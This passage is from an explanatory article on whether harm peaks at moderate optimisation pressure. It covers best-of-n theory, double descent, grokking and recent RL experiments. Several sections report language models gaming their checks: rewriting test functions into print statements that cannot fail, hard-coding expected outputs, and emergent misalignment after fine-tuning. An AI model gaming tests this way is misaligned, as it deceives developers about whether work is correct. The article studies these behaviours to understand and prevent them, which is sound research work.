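The two-bump curve rises, falls, rises and falls again, so it has three turning points. A developer who trusted the theorem would see harm drop from 0.71 at 10 draws to 0.44 at 100, and might reasonably go on to 1,000, which would bring harm back to 0.71.

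Two bumps arise naturally when a developer averages over different kinds of prompt, as most experiments do. Suppose half of all prompts have the first bump and half have the second, perhaps because cheating is easy on some coding tasks and takes an unusual trick on others. Each kind of prompt has a single harm peak, but the average over both kinds is half the right-hand column, so it has two peaks, at about 10 and 1,000 draws.

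The proof contains a fairly subtle error. The slope of expected true reward at pressure n is the average, over winning answers, of r(u) multiplied by the score function. For any fixed n, this product changes sign at most once as u increases, since r(u) is never negative and the score function crosses zero once. The proof then uses a theorem by the mathematician Samuel Karlin that averaging a function over distributions of this kind cannot create extra sign changes. But the theorem doesn't apply here, because it requires the same function to be averaged at every level of pressure. This function changes with n, since the score function 1/n + ln u crosses zero at a different rank for each n.

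Khalaf and colleagues repeat the claim in the slides for the conference version. They call a method "greedy" if more pressure makes higher-scoring answers more likely, and state that expected true reward under any greedy method has at most one extremum. The paper was a spotlight at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference, so readers may well take the theorem as settled.

Expected harm also falls and then rises under best-of-Poisson, another method that Khalaf and colleagues propose. It draws K + 1 answers, where K is a Poisson variable with mean μ, and keeps the one with the highest score. Its density near the top rank is almost the same as that of best-of-n, and with the two bumps its expected harm is about 0.69 at μ = 10, 0.44 at μ = 100 and 0.71 at μ = 1,000.

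The slope test has a separate problem. Take a true reward of r(u) = (u − 0.1)², which falls slightly over the bottom tenth of answers and rises over the rest. Its slope is −0.2 at rank 0 and 1.8 at rank 1, so the test predicts reward grokking, an initial fall followed by a rise. In fact

expected true reward = n/(n + 2) − 0.2n/(n + 1) + 0.01

which is 0.24 at one draw, 0.38 at two and 0.66 at ten, and never falls. The worst answers have little influence because even a single draw ranges over all the answers. Going from one draw to two changes expected true reward by exactly twice the covariance between r(u) and u, so the first step helps if true reward and proxy rank are positively correlated across everything the model writes. The slope at rank 0 is neither here nor there.

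The other half of the test is sound for best-of-n. When n is very large, the slope of expected true reward is close to the slope of r at rank 1, divided by n², so the top-ranked answers determine whether the curve eventually rises or falls.

### What Karlin's result does support

A weaker theorem survives: if true reward turns only once as proxy rank increases, expected true reward turns at most once as pressure increases. The same holds for harm. For best-of-n it has a short proof, which works by first getting the changing score function out of the way. Integrating by parts gives

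expected true reward = r(1) − ∫ r′(u)·uⁿ du

where r′ is the slope of r and the integral runs from 0 to 1. Differentiating with respect to n gives

slope of expected true reward = ∫ r′(u)·(−ln u)·uⁿ du

The factor −ln u is positive, so ranks where r is rising add to the total, and ranks where r is falling subtract from it. Only the factor uⁿ depends on n.

Suppose r rises up to some rank u* and falls after it. Dividing the expression by (u*)ⁿ does not change its sign and gives each rank u a weight of (u/u*)ⁿ. As n increases, this weight shrinks for ranks below u*, where the contributions are positive, and grows for ranks above u*, where they are negative. The total can therefore change sign at most once, from positive to negative. If r falls first and then rises, the same argument applies with the signs reversed.

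Karlin's theorem extends this to any number of turning points. As a function of n, expected true reward can have no more turning points than r has in u, though it may have fewer. The two-bump curve has three turning points in u, and its expected true reward has three in n, the most the theorem allows. The curve (u − 0.1)² has one turning point in u, but its expected true reward has none for n ≥ 1.

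The same limit applies to exponential reweighting, the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Khalaf and colleagues find that best-of-Poisson comes within 0.007 nats of this ideal at the same expected proxy reward, at least when proxy rewards are uniformly distributed. Actual training runs may not come close to the ideal.

This weaker theorem is also enough to explain the paper's first experiment. Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one prompt from a dataset of Reddit summaries and scored them with a small reward model. They set the true reward equal to the proxy for all but the top-scoring responses, and made it fall linearly as the proxy rose among those. True reward therefore turned exactly once as proxy rank increased, so the best-of-n curves rose and fell once, as expected, and the experiment could not have revealed a second turn.

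Their second experiment used trained proxies with 44 million parameters each, fitted to 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger reward model. In some runs, true reward peaked and then fell. In others, the proxy conflicted with true reward from the start, and the best policy was not to select at all. These results are informative about benefit peaks, but they don't show how often real harm curves have one bump rather than several. The wider theory is also unsettled. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) reopen the question of whether best-of-n is statistically suboptimal and vulnerable to reward hacking.

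### The highest-scoring behaviour decides

As n grows without limit, expected harm approaches h(1), the harm done by the highest-scoring answers. Strong pressure is therefore safer than moderate pressure only if the highest-scoring behaviour is the intended behaviour, or at least much less harmful than what moderate pressure selects.

To illustrate this condition with the coding example, suppose that 89% of a model's programs fail most of the tests without cheating, 10% contain enough hardcoded outputs to pass 95 of the 100 tests, and 1% solve the task and pass all 100. Best-of-n selects a cheating program when the n samples include at least one cheat and no full solution, which has probability 0.99ⁿ − 0.89ⁿ.

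Now suppose that one in a hundred of those apparent solutions is really a more thorough cheat that recognises every test and returns a stored answer. These cheats also run faster than genuine solutions, and the scorer uses speed to break ties. They make up only 0.01% of the model's output, but they have the highest score.

| Answers drawn (n) | Chance of shipping a cheat, if honest solutions score highest | Chance of shipping a cheat, if the rare cheat scores highest |
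|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 59% | 59% |
| 23 | 73% | 73% |
| 100 | 37% | 38% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | Below 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | Below 0.1% | 63% |

The two columns are almost identical up to 100 draws. In both, harm peaks at 23 draws and cheating then falls steeply as pressure increases, but only one is safe under strong pressure. Inspecting the model's ordinary output would probably not help a developer tell them apart, since a random sample of 1,000 programs has a 90% chance of containing no thorough cheats.

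The first column also shows how a harm peak can go unnoticed. In that version, the share of shipped programs that solve the task is 1% at one draw, 10% at ten, 63% at a hundred and nearly 100% at a thousand. A developer who tracked only this share would see steady improvement, but would not see that most of the programs shipped at moderate pressure were cheats.

Selection produces a harm peak at moderate pressure only if cheats score higher than ordinary attempts but lower than honest solutions. Suppose the hardcoded programs also passed all 100 tests and ties were broken at random. There would be ten cheats for every honest solution among the top scorers, so the chance of shipping a cheat would climb from 10% towards 91% as selection became stronger, and stay there. This could realistically happen with unit tests, because a program that stores every expected output passes all of them.

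Heavy-tailed errors in the scorer make the winner essentially random under extreme pressure. Harm could then fall from its peak, but only to the level of the starting model.

Direct measurement at the top of the score range is difficult because so few responses fall there. In their second experiment, Khalaf and colleagues scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, which is a large set for this kind of work. But with 10,000 draws, the winner comes from roughly the top 1/10,000 of answers, and each prompt's sample has only about one response in that region. Pooling the prompts helps if the same kind of behaviour tends to score highest on all of them. Otherwise, the estimate for strong pressure is based on very few answers of each kind.

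### Why stopping early can make matters worse

When harm peaks at moderate optimisation pressure, early stopping, the natural remedy for over-optimisation, can leave a system near that peak. In the first worked example, a developer who cut back from 1,000 draws to 10 as a precaution would raise expected harm from 0.03 to 0.68. A KL penalty strong enough to keep the model at a similar distance from its starting point would carry the same risk.

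Reducing pressure only partway can also increase harm. At 30 draws, expected harm is 0.50. Cutting to 20 or 10 draws raises it, and the developer has to cut below 3 draws to bring it under 0.50.

More pressure isn't necessarily safer, because going above 30 draws helps only if the top-scoring answers are harmless, and the developer may be unable to check that. Going back to a single draw returns harm to the starting model's level, however harmful the top-scoring answers are. A cautious developer who suspects a harm peak but knows little about the highest-scoring answers should probably stop using the proxy and accept lower average quality.

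Automatic tuning needs the same care. HedgeTune, an algorithm from Khalaf and colleagues, takes a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores and looks for the level of pressure at which the slope of expected true reward is zero. For best-of-n, this slope equals the covariance between true reward and ln u among the winning answers. At a benefit peak, the algorithm returns the best setting, as intended. But the slope is also zero at the bottom of a dip, and the algorithm as listed doesn't check which of the two it has found. If true reward is 1 − h(u), with the single-bump h from the first example, the slope is zero at n = 9.49. HedgeTune would round this to 9 draws, which ties for the most harmful setting.

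To fix this, the developer can use the same sample of scored answers to estimate expected true reward at every n in a chosen range, then compare those values directly, including both ends of the range. Khalaf and colleagues note that an ordinary search over settings also finds a good operating point. Such a search doesn't assume that the curve turns only once, so two bumps would not make it unreliable within the range it covers.

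A training run reaches strong pressure only by passing through moderate pressure, whereas a developer using best-of-n can select from 1,000 draws without ever using an answer selected from 10. If the training budget runs out halfway, or someone releases an intermediate checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through the run), the model in use may be the one at the peak of risk.

The curve h(u) may also change during training. Best-of-n only chooses among answers that the starting model gives, so the harm at each rank is the same at every n. Training can produce kinds of answers that were vanishingly rare at the start, including new cheats and new solutions, and it can change which answers score highest. The weaker theorem doesn't cover these changes, so harm could change direction several times during training even in a system that starts with a single bump.

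## Does double descent show the same pattern?

Double descent has the same shape as a harm peak, but the quantity that peaks is ordinary prediction error. As a model grows, its error on new examples (the test error) falls, rises to a peak at about the interpolation threshold, which is the size where the model can only just fit all its training data, and then falls again.

*Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) gave double descent its name. In one experiment, they trained simple models on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Each model combined random features, which are fixed, randomly chosen functions of the image. With 10,000 features, as many as there were images, the model fitted the training set exactly but was useless on new digits. With many more features, it beat the best of the small models. Small neural networks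 and random forests, which average many decision trees, gave similar curves. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces the peak in test error to work by Manfred Opper three decades before the 2018 paper.

### Model size, training time and sample size

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found the peak in modern networks and showed that increasing model size is only one way to reach it. They define the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it gets close to zero training error. They hypothesise that increasing this complexity reliably helps when it is well below or well above the number of training examples in use, and may hurt when the two are close.

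To study double descent by model size, researchers trained image classifiers of different widths after making 15% of the training labels wrong. Test error peaked where the networks were just wide enough to fit the training set, wrong labels included.

Double descent over training time appears within a single run. In a large network trained with 20% wrong labels, test error fell, rose as training error approached zero, and fell again. A medium-sized network, which could barely fit the data by the end of training, had a U-shaped test error curve and did best if stopped early. The smallest networks improved throughout training.

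Double descent by sample size runs in the other direction. Extra data makes the training set harder to fit, which can push a large model back towards the interpolation threshold. Some translation models did worse when trained on 18,000 sentence pairs than on 4,000.

Only double descent over training time varies optimisation pressure directly. Model size is a loose stand-in for pressure, and adding data is not a form of pressure. Nakkiran and colleagues also report preliminary signs of double descent when they varied the strength of regularisation in a fixed model. Regularisation strength is closer to the measure of pressure that Karwowski and colleagues use.

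Wrong labels make the peak much more pronounced. Without them, networks trained on a ten-category image set showed only a plateau, although a hundred-category set still produced a peak.

### Deriving the peak in least squares

Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. Suppose there are 100 training examples, each with p features drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The outcome is a weighted sum of the features plus noise with variance 1. We use least squares, choosing the coefficients that minimise the squared error on the training examples. If many sets of coefficients fit perfectly, we take the set with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, which is also the solution gradient descent reaches when it starts from zero.

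Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, give an exact formula for the test error. The part that comes from fitting noise, known as the variance term, is

p/(99 − p) for fewer than 99 features, and 100/(p − 101) for more than 101

The first expression follows from the errors in the individual coefficients. The features of a new example are independent with variance 1, so the expected squared prediction error is the sum of the squared errors in the coefficients. Least squares estimates each coefficient from the part of that feature's column of 100 training values that is orthogonal to the other p − 1 columns. This part has 101 − p free dimensions, so its squared length follows a chi-squared distribution with 101 − p degrees of freedom. The coefficient's expected squared error is the average of one over that squared length, which is 1/(99 − p). Adding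 up p coefficients gives p/(99 − p).

Above the threshold, examples and features swap roles. The fit passes through every example, so it has to match each example's noise without changing its predictions for the other 99. It can use only the part of the example's feature values that cannot be built from those of the other 99, and this part has p − 99 free dimensions. Matching one example's noise therefore shifts the coefficients by an average squared distance of 1/(p − 101). Since the noise in different examples is independent, these averages add up to 100/(p − 101).

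| Features (p) | Variance term |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 99 to 101 | Infinite |
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

The infinite values are averages over all possible training sets. Any one training set almost surely gives a finite error, but huge errors are common enough that the average diverges.

At 100 features, only one set of coefficients fits all 100 examples exactly, including their noise. Each example's feature values have a squared length of about 100, of which only about 1 is independent of the other examples, so the coefficients must change a lot to match even a little noise. At 1,000 features, the independent part is about 901, so a small change is enough, and the smallest of the many perfect fits has fairly small coefficients. In Belkin and colleagues' example of curves through ten points, the size of the coefficients,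 on a common scale, was about 695 with 40 random features and 159 with 4,000. Windows on Theory's *Deep Double Descent* (2019), a blog post by one of Nakkiran's co-authors, describes this as the difference between going "all in" on overfitting and "barely overfitting".

### Which side of the peak is better?

The table leaves out the bias term, which is the error from losing part of the signal. When the number of features, p, exceeds 100, 100 examples determine the coefficients along only 100 of the p directions, and choosing the smallest coefficients that fit the data loses an average share of 1 − 100/p of the signal. Suppose the squares of the true coefficients sum to 1 and all the useful features are among the first ten. The error beyond the unavoidable noise is then 0.11 with those ten features, 1.5 with 200 and 1.01 with 1,000. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1.0, so the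 second descent ends no better than ignoring the features.

Larger models do better when useful information is spread thinly over many features, because small models miss much of the signal and what they miss acts as extra noise. Belkin and colleagues plot a case with 40 examples, a signal of 1, noise variance of 0.04, and 100 weak features that enter the model in random order. By their formula, total error is 1.04 with no features, infinite at around 40, and 0.67 with all 100. If the most useful features enter first, the best model is at or below the threshold. Mid-sized models do badly in every case, but whether small or large models do better depends on the problem. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also warns that double descent does not mean larger models always generalise better.

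The same calculation explains why more data can hurt. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, considers 1,000 features, a signal of 1 and noise variance of 0.01. With n examples, for n below 1,000, the error beyond noise is approximately

(1 − n/1,000) + 0.01 × n/(1,000 − n)

The error is 0.51 at 500 examples, 0.19 at 900 and 1.0 at 990. Adding 90 examples to the 900 makes it about five times as large. Past 1,000 examples it falls again, to about 0.1 at 1,100.

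These results are exact or nearly exact for linear models. Deep networks probably have a similar mechanism, but nobody has proved it in general. OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of the 2019 experiments, leaves the mechanism an open question, and *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) still describes it as not fully understood.

### Regularisation can remove the peak

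The peak depends on training that lets the coefficients grow freely. Ridge regression penalises large coefficients by adding a constant λ times the sum of their squares to the squared error. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) proves that with the best λ, expected test error in isotropic Gaussian regression never rises as data or model size increases. For a model that includes all the relevant features, the best λ is the number of features times the noise variance, divided by the signal. With 100 features, 100 examples, and signal and noise both equal to 1, the best λ is 100. The error beyond noise is then about 0.62, compared with infinity without the penalty.

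They also found that well-chosen regularisation made test error largely monotonic in image networks of increasing size. The best strength varied with network size, so no fixed penalty would have worked for all of them. The guarantee does not extend to every kind of data. In a two-feature counterexample with occasional very noisy outcomes, the best achievable error rises slightly, from under 8.157 with one example to over 8.179 with two.

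Stopping training at the best moment often removes the peak too, although Nakkiran and colleagues found at least one set of image networks where it did not. Regularisation therefore works better here than in the best-of-n example, where a KL penalty could keep a system close to its most harmful setting.

Many systems may never come near the peak. Belkin and colleagues estimate that fitting ImageNet, with about a million images and a thousand categories, could take around a billion parameters, more than many image networks of the time had. These networks would be below the interpolation threshold, where the classical U-shaped curve describes test error better.

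### Grokking

In some training runs, a network generalises to new examples only long after it has memorised its training data, which is called grokking. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to fill in tables of operations such as division modulo 97, where whole numbers wrap around after 96. With half the table as training data, the network got almost all training questions right within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalising until 100,000 steps, and needed nearly a million to do as well on the held-out questions.

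Whether the run contains a peak depends on the measure. Accuracy on held-out questions stayed near chance and then rose, so wrong answers never became much more common partway through. Held-out loss, which also penalises confidence in wrong answers, rose between about step 100 and about step 100,000, probably because the network was becoming more confident in its wrong answers, and then fell.

Longer training does not always help. On one operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, Power and colleagues' networks never generalised within the training budget, even with 95% of the table as training data. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports that a substantial drop in test accuracy, which it calls anti-grokking, can also occur long after grokking.

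Most explanations involve a fast way of fitting the training data and a slower way that generalises. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, focus on the overall size of the weights. Training loss is low at any sufficiently large size, but test loss is low only in a middle range. A network that starts with large weights can therefore memorise quickly and then take a long time to reach that range. Using this idea, they produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic tasks. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) summarises Nanda and colleagues' 2023 explanation as a competition between memorising and generalising circuits, driven by weight decay, a form of regularisation that steadily shrinks the weights.

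Weight decay can't be the whole story, because the million-step division run used none. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, analyse a simple model that generalises late with or without it. One weak core feature determines the label, and hundreds of nuisance features are pure noise. The model quickly fits the training labels with the nuisance features and only slowly learns the core one. The final weight on the core feature is

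1 − λ/(εq), or zero if that is negative

where λ is the weight decay, ε is the strength of the core feature and q is roughly the share of the training labels that nuisance features can't fit. With 400 examples and 360 nuisance features, q is about 0.1, and the model needs a core weight of about 0.83 to reach 95% test accuracy. If λ = 0.001, a core feature of strength 0.1 ends with a weight of 0.9, which is enough, but one of strength 0.01 ends with zero and the model never gets there.

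The same model links grokking to double descent. When the number of nuisance features is close to the number of examples, such as 395 features and 400 examples, the leftover nuisance weights fade very slowly, which delays generalisation further. Davies (2023) had already suggested in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* that both phenomena arise because networks learn different patterns at different speeds.

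Grokking is well understood in some simple models, and *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that it occurs in ridge regression. It is less well understood in networks in general. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, calls it "poorly understood despite extensive empirical study". According to *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026), a 2026 survey by Bertolotti and Cazzola found uneven support for the existing explanations across tasks and architectures.

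### From prediction error to misbehaviour

Double descent shows that a middle setting can be the worst one, and in linear regression we know exactly why. It is only weak evidence about reward hacking or deception, because the experiments measured how well models predict labels or fill in answers, not whether they cheat or deceive. Khalaf and colleagues' "reward grokking" is unrelated to grokking despite its name. U-shaped scaling, where larger models get worse at a task before getting better, is also a separate finding.

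The mechanisms also differ, which matters for safety. In best-of-n sampling, strong pressure removes cheats if honest answers score higher. Beyond the interpolation threshold, every fit has the same perfect training score, so the score cannot be used to distinguish good fits from bad ones. The second descent occurs because training tends to pick the fits with small coefficients, which happen to suit many prediction problems.

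The pattern would carry over to a coding model that passes all its tests only if training favoured honest solutions over cheats with the same score. It might do so when the cheat is a long list of stored answers, which is more complicated than a real solution. But a short trick that makes the test program report success is simpler than either, so a bias towards simplicity would favour the cheat.

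## Does undesired behaviour rise or fall as training continues?

Several recent experiments track reward hacking or broader misbehaviour over a training run. In most of them, misbehaviour rises as training continues and then stays high. In one well-documented case, hacking attempts dip early in training and then rise again, which is the opposite of a peak. In none of these experiments does misbehaviour peak and then fall for good, although many of the runs were too short to reveal a late fall.

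### Hacking that stops and then returns

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini (4 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard programming puzzles from LeetCode. A program earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 more for passing every test. The researchers also let the models rewrite the function that runs the tests, though no prompt suggested doing so. A model could therefore earn full marks either by solving the puzzle or by replacing the tests with ones that always pass.

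The training method was GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each problem and training favours those that score above the group's average. Each step used 16 answers to each of 16 puzzles, and each run lasted 200 steps. The runs went through three phases:

| Training steps | Attempts to rewrite the tests | Successful hacks | Correct solutions |
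|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to about 10 | Common | Rare | Rare |
| About 10 to 25 | Much less common | Rare | Still few |
| From about 25 | Dominant | Dominant | Rare |

In the first phase, the models rewrote the tests, but the new tests still compared the program's output with expected values, and the models' own programs usually failed them. These attempts earned no extra reward, so training made them less common, and the models tried to solve the puzzles instead, without much success. From about step 25 they went back to rewriting the tests, but this time they replaced the checks with print statements, which cannot fail. Both models went through the same three phases with all five random seeds.

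After training models with access to the tests, Wu and Tang gave them new puzzles and access to the tests again. Phi-4-mini hacked 99.9% of the time and Llama 78.9%. Versions trained without access hacked only 2.5% and 1.9% of the time when given access. Training with access also damaged honest performance. With the tests locked, Phi-4-mini solved 1.2% of new puzzles, compared with 15.2% for the version trained without access.

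Attempts to cheat fell and then rose again during training, so the model looked safest in the middle here. A developer who inspected it at step 5 and again at step 20 would have seen fewer attempts the second time, and might well have concluded that training was fixing the problem. Successful hacks were already rare in the first phase and rose only in the third, so neither measure peaked in the middle of training.

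Wu and Tang suggest that the honest attempts in the middle phase taught the models what passing code looks like, which made their later hacks more effective. They did not test this. A simpler explanation is that the print trick could have turned up a few times by chance in the roughly 6,400 answers a run has produced by step 25, and training would have made it more common each time it earned full marks.

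Wu and Tang acknowledge that the set-up is deliberately artificial, since developers can normally lock the tests. They chose models from before reinforcement learning with automatic checks became routine, so that earlier training of this kind wouldn't affect the results. Two newer Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, ended with hacking rates of 79.0% and 75.2% in the same environment. Wu and Tang give only the final rates for these models, so it is unclear whether hacking also dipped during training.

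### Why the hacking came back

Wu and Tang attribute the return of hacking to too little reward from honest solutions in the middle phase. In the first of two tests of this explanation, they replaced the medium and hard puzzles with easy and medium ones. Phi-4-mini then kept solving puzzles honestly and never went back to hacking, but Llama, which still solved fewer puzzles, did.

In the second test, they capped how many correct solutions could influence each weight update. The caps ranged from 50 to 10 per step, out of 256 answers. With lower caps, the honest phase was shorter and successful hacking took over sooner in both models. This is the better test of cause, because easy puzzles differ from hard ones in many ways, whereas the cap changes only how much honest solutions count.

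The arithmetic of GRPO shows why a shortage matters so much. Each answer's influence on training is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If a fraction p of the answers earn full marks and the rest merely compile, each full-mark answer has an influence of

√((1 − p)/p)

Suppose one of 16 answers is a successful hack and the other 15 fail. The hack's influence is 3.87, and no honest answer has a positive influence. If eight of the other answers are correct solutions instead, the hack still earns 3.5 points, but its influence falls to 0.88, the same as that of each correct solution. The honest solutions then have a combined influence of 7.1, eight times that of the hack. If all 16 answers fail, their influence is zero and the model learns nothing from that puzzle.

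Wu and Tang's remedy changes this balance. They compared the models' internal activations on pairs of sentences about everyday situations, one describing a shortcut and the other honest work, and took the average difference as a "shortcut" direction. Answers that hacked the tests scored much higher along this direction than answers that didn't. When Wu and Tang reduced the reward for high-scoring answers during training, the final hacking rate fell to 24.9% for Phi-4-mini and 15.1% for Llama. With a more ordinary penalty, based on another language model's judgement of whether an answer was a hack, the rates were 31.6% and 23.6%. Most of the rise was therefore avoidable without shortening the run, though neither penalty removed hacking completely.

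### When hacks and correct solutions earn the same reward

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) give a more general account of this competition in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. They study a verifier (an automatic check, such as a set of unit tests) that accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones, which they call hacks. Let p be the share of all answers that the verifier accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are hacks. Correct answers then make up p(1 − q) of all answers, and hacks pq.

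Training raises p, because acceptance is what it rewards. What happens to correctness depends on how fast q changes. With invented figures:

| Stage of training | Accepted (p) | Hacked share of accepted answers (q) | Correct answers | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 10% | 36% | 4% |
| Middle | 60% | 20% | 48% | 12% |
| Late | 90% | 60% | 36% | 54% |

Reward and hacks rise throughout training, while correct answers peak in the middle. Correct answers start to fall once the loss from the growing share of hacks outweighs the gain from higher acceptance.

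Moya and colleagues derive how the balance between hacks and correct answers changes under idealised training, in which the weights move smoothly in the direction that raises acceptance fastest:

growth rate of ln(hacks/correct answers) = p(1 − p) × (leakage + q × D²)

Each kind of answer has a direction of change in the weights that makes it more probable. D is the distance between the directions for hacks and for correct answers. The term q × D² is never negative, and it grows as hacks become more common, because hacks then account for more of the reward. Leakage can be positive or negative, and is positive when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers.

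The simplest case has three possible answers (one correct, one hack and one rejected), and training adjusts a separate score for each. Leakage is then −1 and D² is 2, so the right-hand side becomes p(1 − p)(2q − 1). The hacked share rises if hacks already make up more than half of the accepted answers, and falls if they make up less than half. Whichever accepted answer is more common at the start stays more common, so the hacked share never changes direction.

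Because a language model's answers share weights, correctness can reverse direction during training. Moya and colleagues simulated a simple policy with shared features. When hacks were 10% of accepted answers at the start, correctness improved as reward increased. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. In the 30% run, the hacked share grew even though hacks began in the minority, so leakage must have been less of an obstacle than in the three-answer case.

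They then trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that had those two digits right and earlier ones wrong, so copying the hint was a hack. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Before GRPO, the researchers had fine-tuned the model on equal numbers of hacks and correct answers. The experiment therefore shows how quickly training can amplify a hack the model has already learned, but provides little evidence about how a model would discover one.

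The factor p(1 − p) also affects whether hacking would later decline. It is 0.25 when the verifier accepts half of all answers, but about 0.006 at 99.4% acceptance. If most answers are hacks by then, there is little pressure left to replace them, and it still comes from a verifier that scores them the same as correct answers. We should then expect hacking to level off at a high rate, as in best-of-n sampling when cheats and honest answers tie for the top score.

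A developer can't tell from the reward curve which side of the benefit peak the model is on. Moya and colleagues prove that when the verifier is the only source of information about correctness, a complete record of prompts, answers, rewards and weights looks the same whether the accepted answers are all correct or include hacks. More data of the same kind doesn't help, but checking answers independently of the verifier does. In the digit task, when the researchers audited a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to push the model away from hacks, 95.2% of its test answers were correct, compared with 97.2% when they audited all the accepted answers.

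### Predicting when hacking takes over

If honest reward holds hacking back, the order and difficulty of the training problems should affect when hacking takes over. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict the timing before a run starts. They define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the model's answers are hacks.

They collected 325 training runs on LeetCode puzzles, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. In one environment, the model could supply its own test function, much as in Wu and Tang's experiment. In the other, the prompt showed a few example tests, and a program could pass by hard-coding their expected outputs. One such program, meant to count the ways of colouring a grid, returned 3, 6 and 580,986 for the three examples and 0 for every other input.

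SimHack is a simulator that tracks, for each puzzle, the probabilities that the model's next answer is correct, a hack or neither. At each simulated step, it draws random answers from these probabilities and then adjusts the probabilities. It estimates the size of the adjustments from real runs, including how much rewarding a hack on one puzzle changes the chance of hacking on others. This spread probably matters a great deal, because the print trick works on every puzzle, whereas an honest solution usually works on only one. A trick that training rewards on hard puzzles can therefore displace honest solutions on easy ones.

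The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model, then used it to predict onset for the larger one under eight training recipes not used to fit it. Its predicted median onset differed from the real one by 11.3% on average. Estimates based on five real runs of the same recipe were off by 23.5%, because onset varies a lot between repeated runs and five is a small sample. But the simulator only has to work for puzzles from the same pool, and it depends on a reliable way of labelling hacks.

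Three of the findings fit the idea of competition:

- Starting with easy puzzles and moving to hard ones brought hacking on earlier than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest that the hard puzzles at the end yield too few correct answers to compete with the hacks.
- Sampling more answers per puzzle could also bring it on earlier. If one answer in a thousand is a hack, 16 answers contain at least one hack 1.6% of the time, and 64 answers contain one 6.2% of the time. Training can't reinforce a trick that never appears.
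- Orderings that the researchers designed to delay hacking, and selected with the simulator, almost doubled the time to onset compared with four ordinary ones. Accuracy before onset was slightly higher too.

Another result seems to conflict with the verifier analysis. A model that hacked more often before training did not always reach onset sooner, whereas in Moya and colleagues' simulations the starting share of hacks was decisive. But the first study measured hacks as a share of all answers, and the simulations measured them as a share of accepted answers. Suppose two models each hack in 1% of their answers, but one solves 1% of puzzles honestly and the other solves 30%. Hacks make up half of the first model's accepted answers and about 3% of the second's, so the same hacking rate would be far more dangerous in the weaker solver.

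Onset is a useful warning, but a run that recovered after 50 steps of heavy hacking would have the same onset as one that never recovered. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) provide a little evidence on what happens later in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B on easier coding puzzles and extended the runs from 400 to 800 steps. Hacking rates on the test puzzles changed only slightly, with neither a delayed surge nor a recovery. They did not extend the runs on harder puzzles.

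### Does emergent misalignment keep growing?

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow flawed data. Betley and colleagues first described it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security holes and the model began to express a wish to harm people in answers to unrelated questions. The optimisation pressure comes from supervised fine-tuning, which has no scorer for the model to exploit. The harm depends on how broadly the model generalises from the flawed examples.

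Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They fine-tuned each open model twice on insecure code and twice on secure code, then had it complete 240 neutral sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. Another language model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. A model counted as misaligned if it scored significantly lower after training on insecure code than after training on secure code. This comparison separates the effect of the insecure code from that of fine-tuning in general.

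GPT-4o again became misaligned. Of the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both very large, did so in both runs. Three others did so in one run.

The researchers saved checkpoints of the open models every few steps to see when the harm appeared. In one DeepSeek-V3.1 run, the alignment gap stayed near zero until step 8 of 40 and then widened sharply. By step 8, the model had already learned 93% of the insecure-coding task. Across the seven runs with misalignment, the last safe checkpoint came between steps 8 and 36, when the models had learned an average of 93% of the task. In five of the seven, stopping at that checkpoint kept at least 90% of what the model had learned.

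That average is probably somewhat optimistic. A checkpoint counted as "safe" if it showed no statistically significant drop in alignment, and a small drop could easily fall short of significance. A stricter standard would put the safe point earlier in training.

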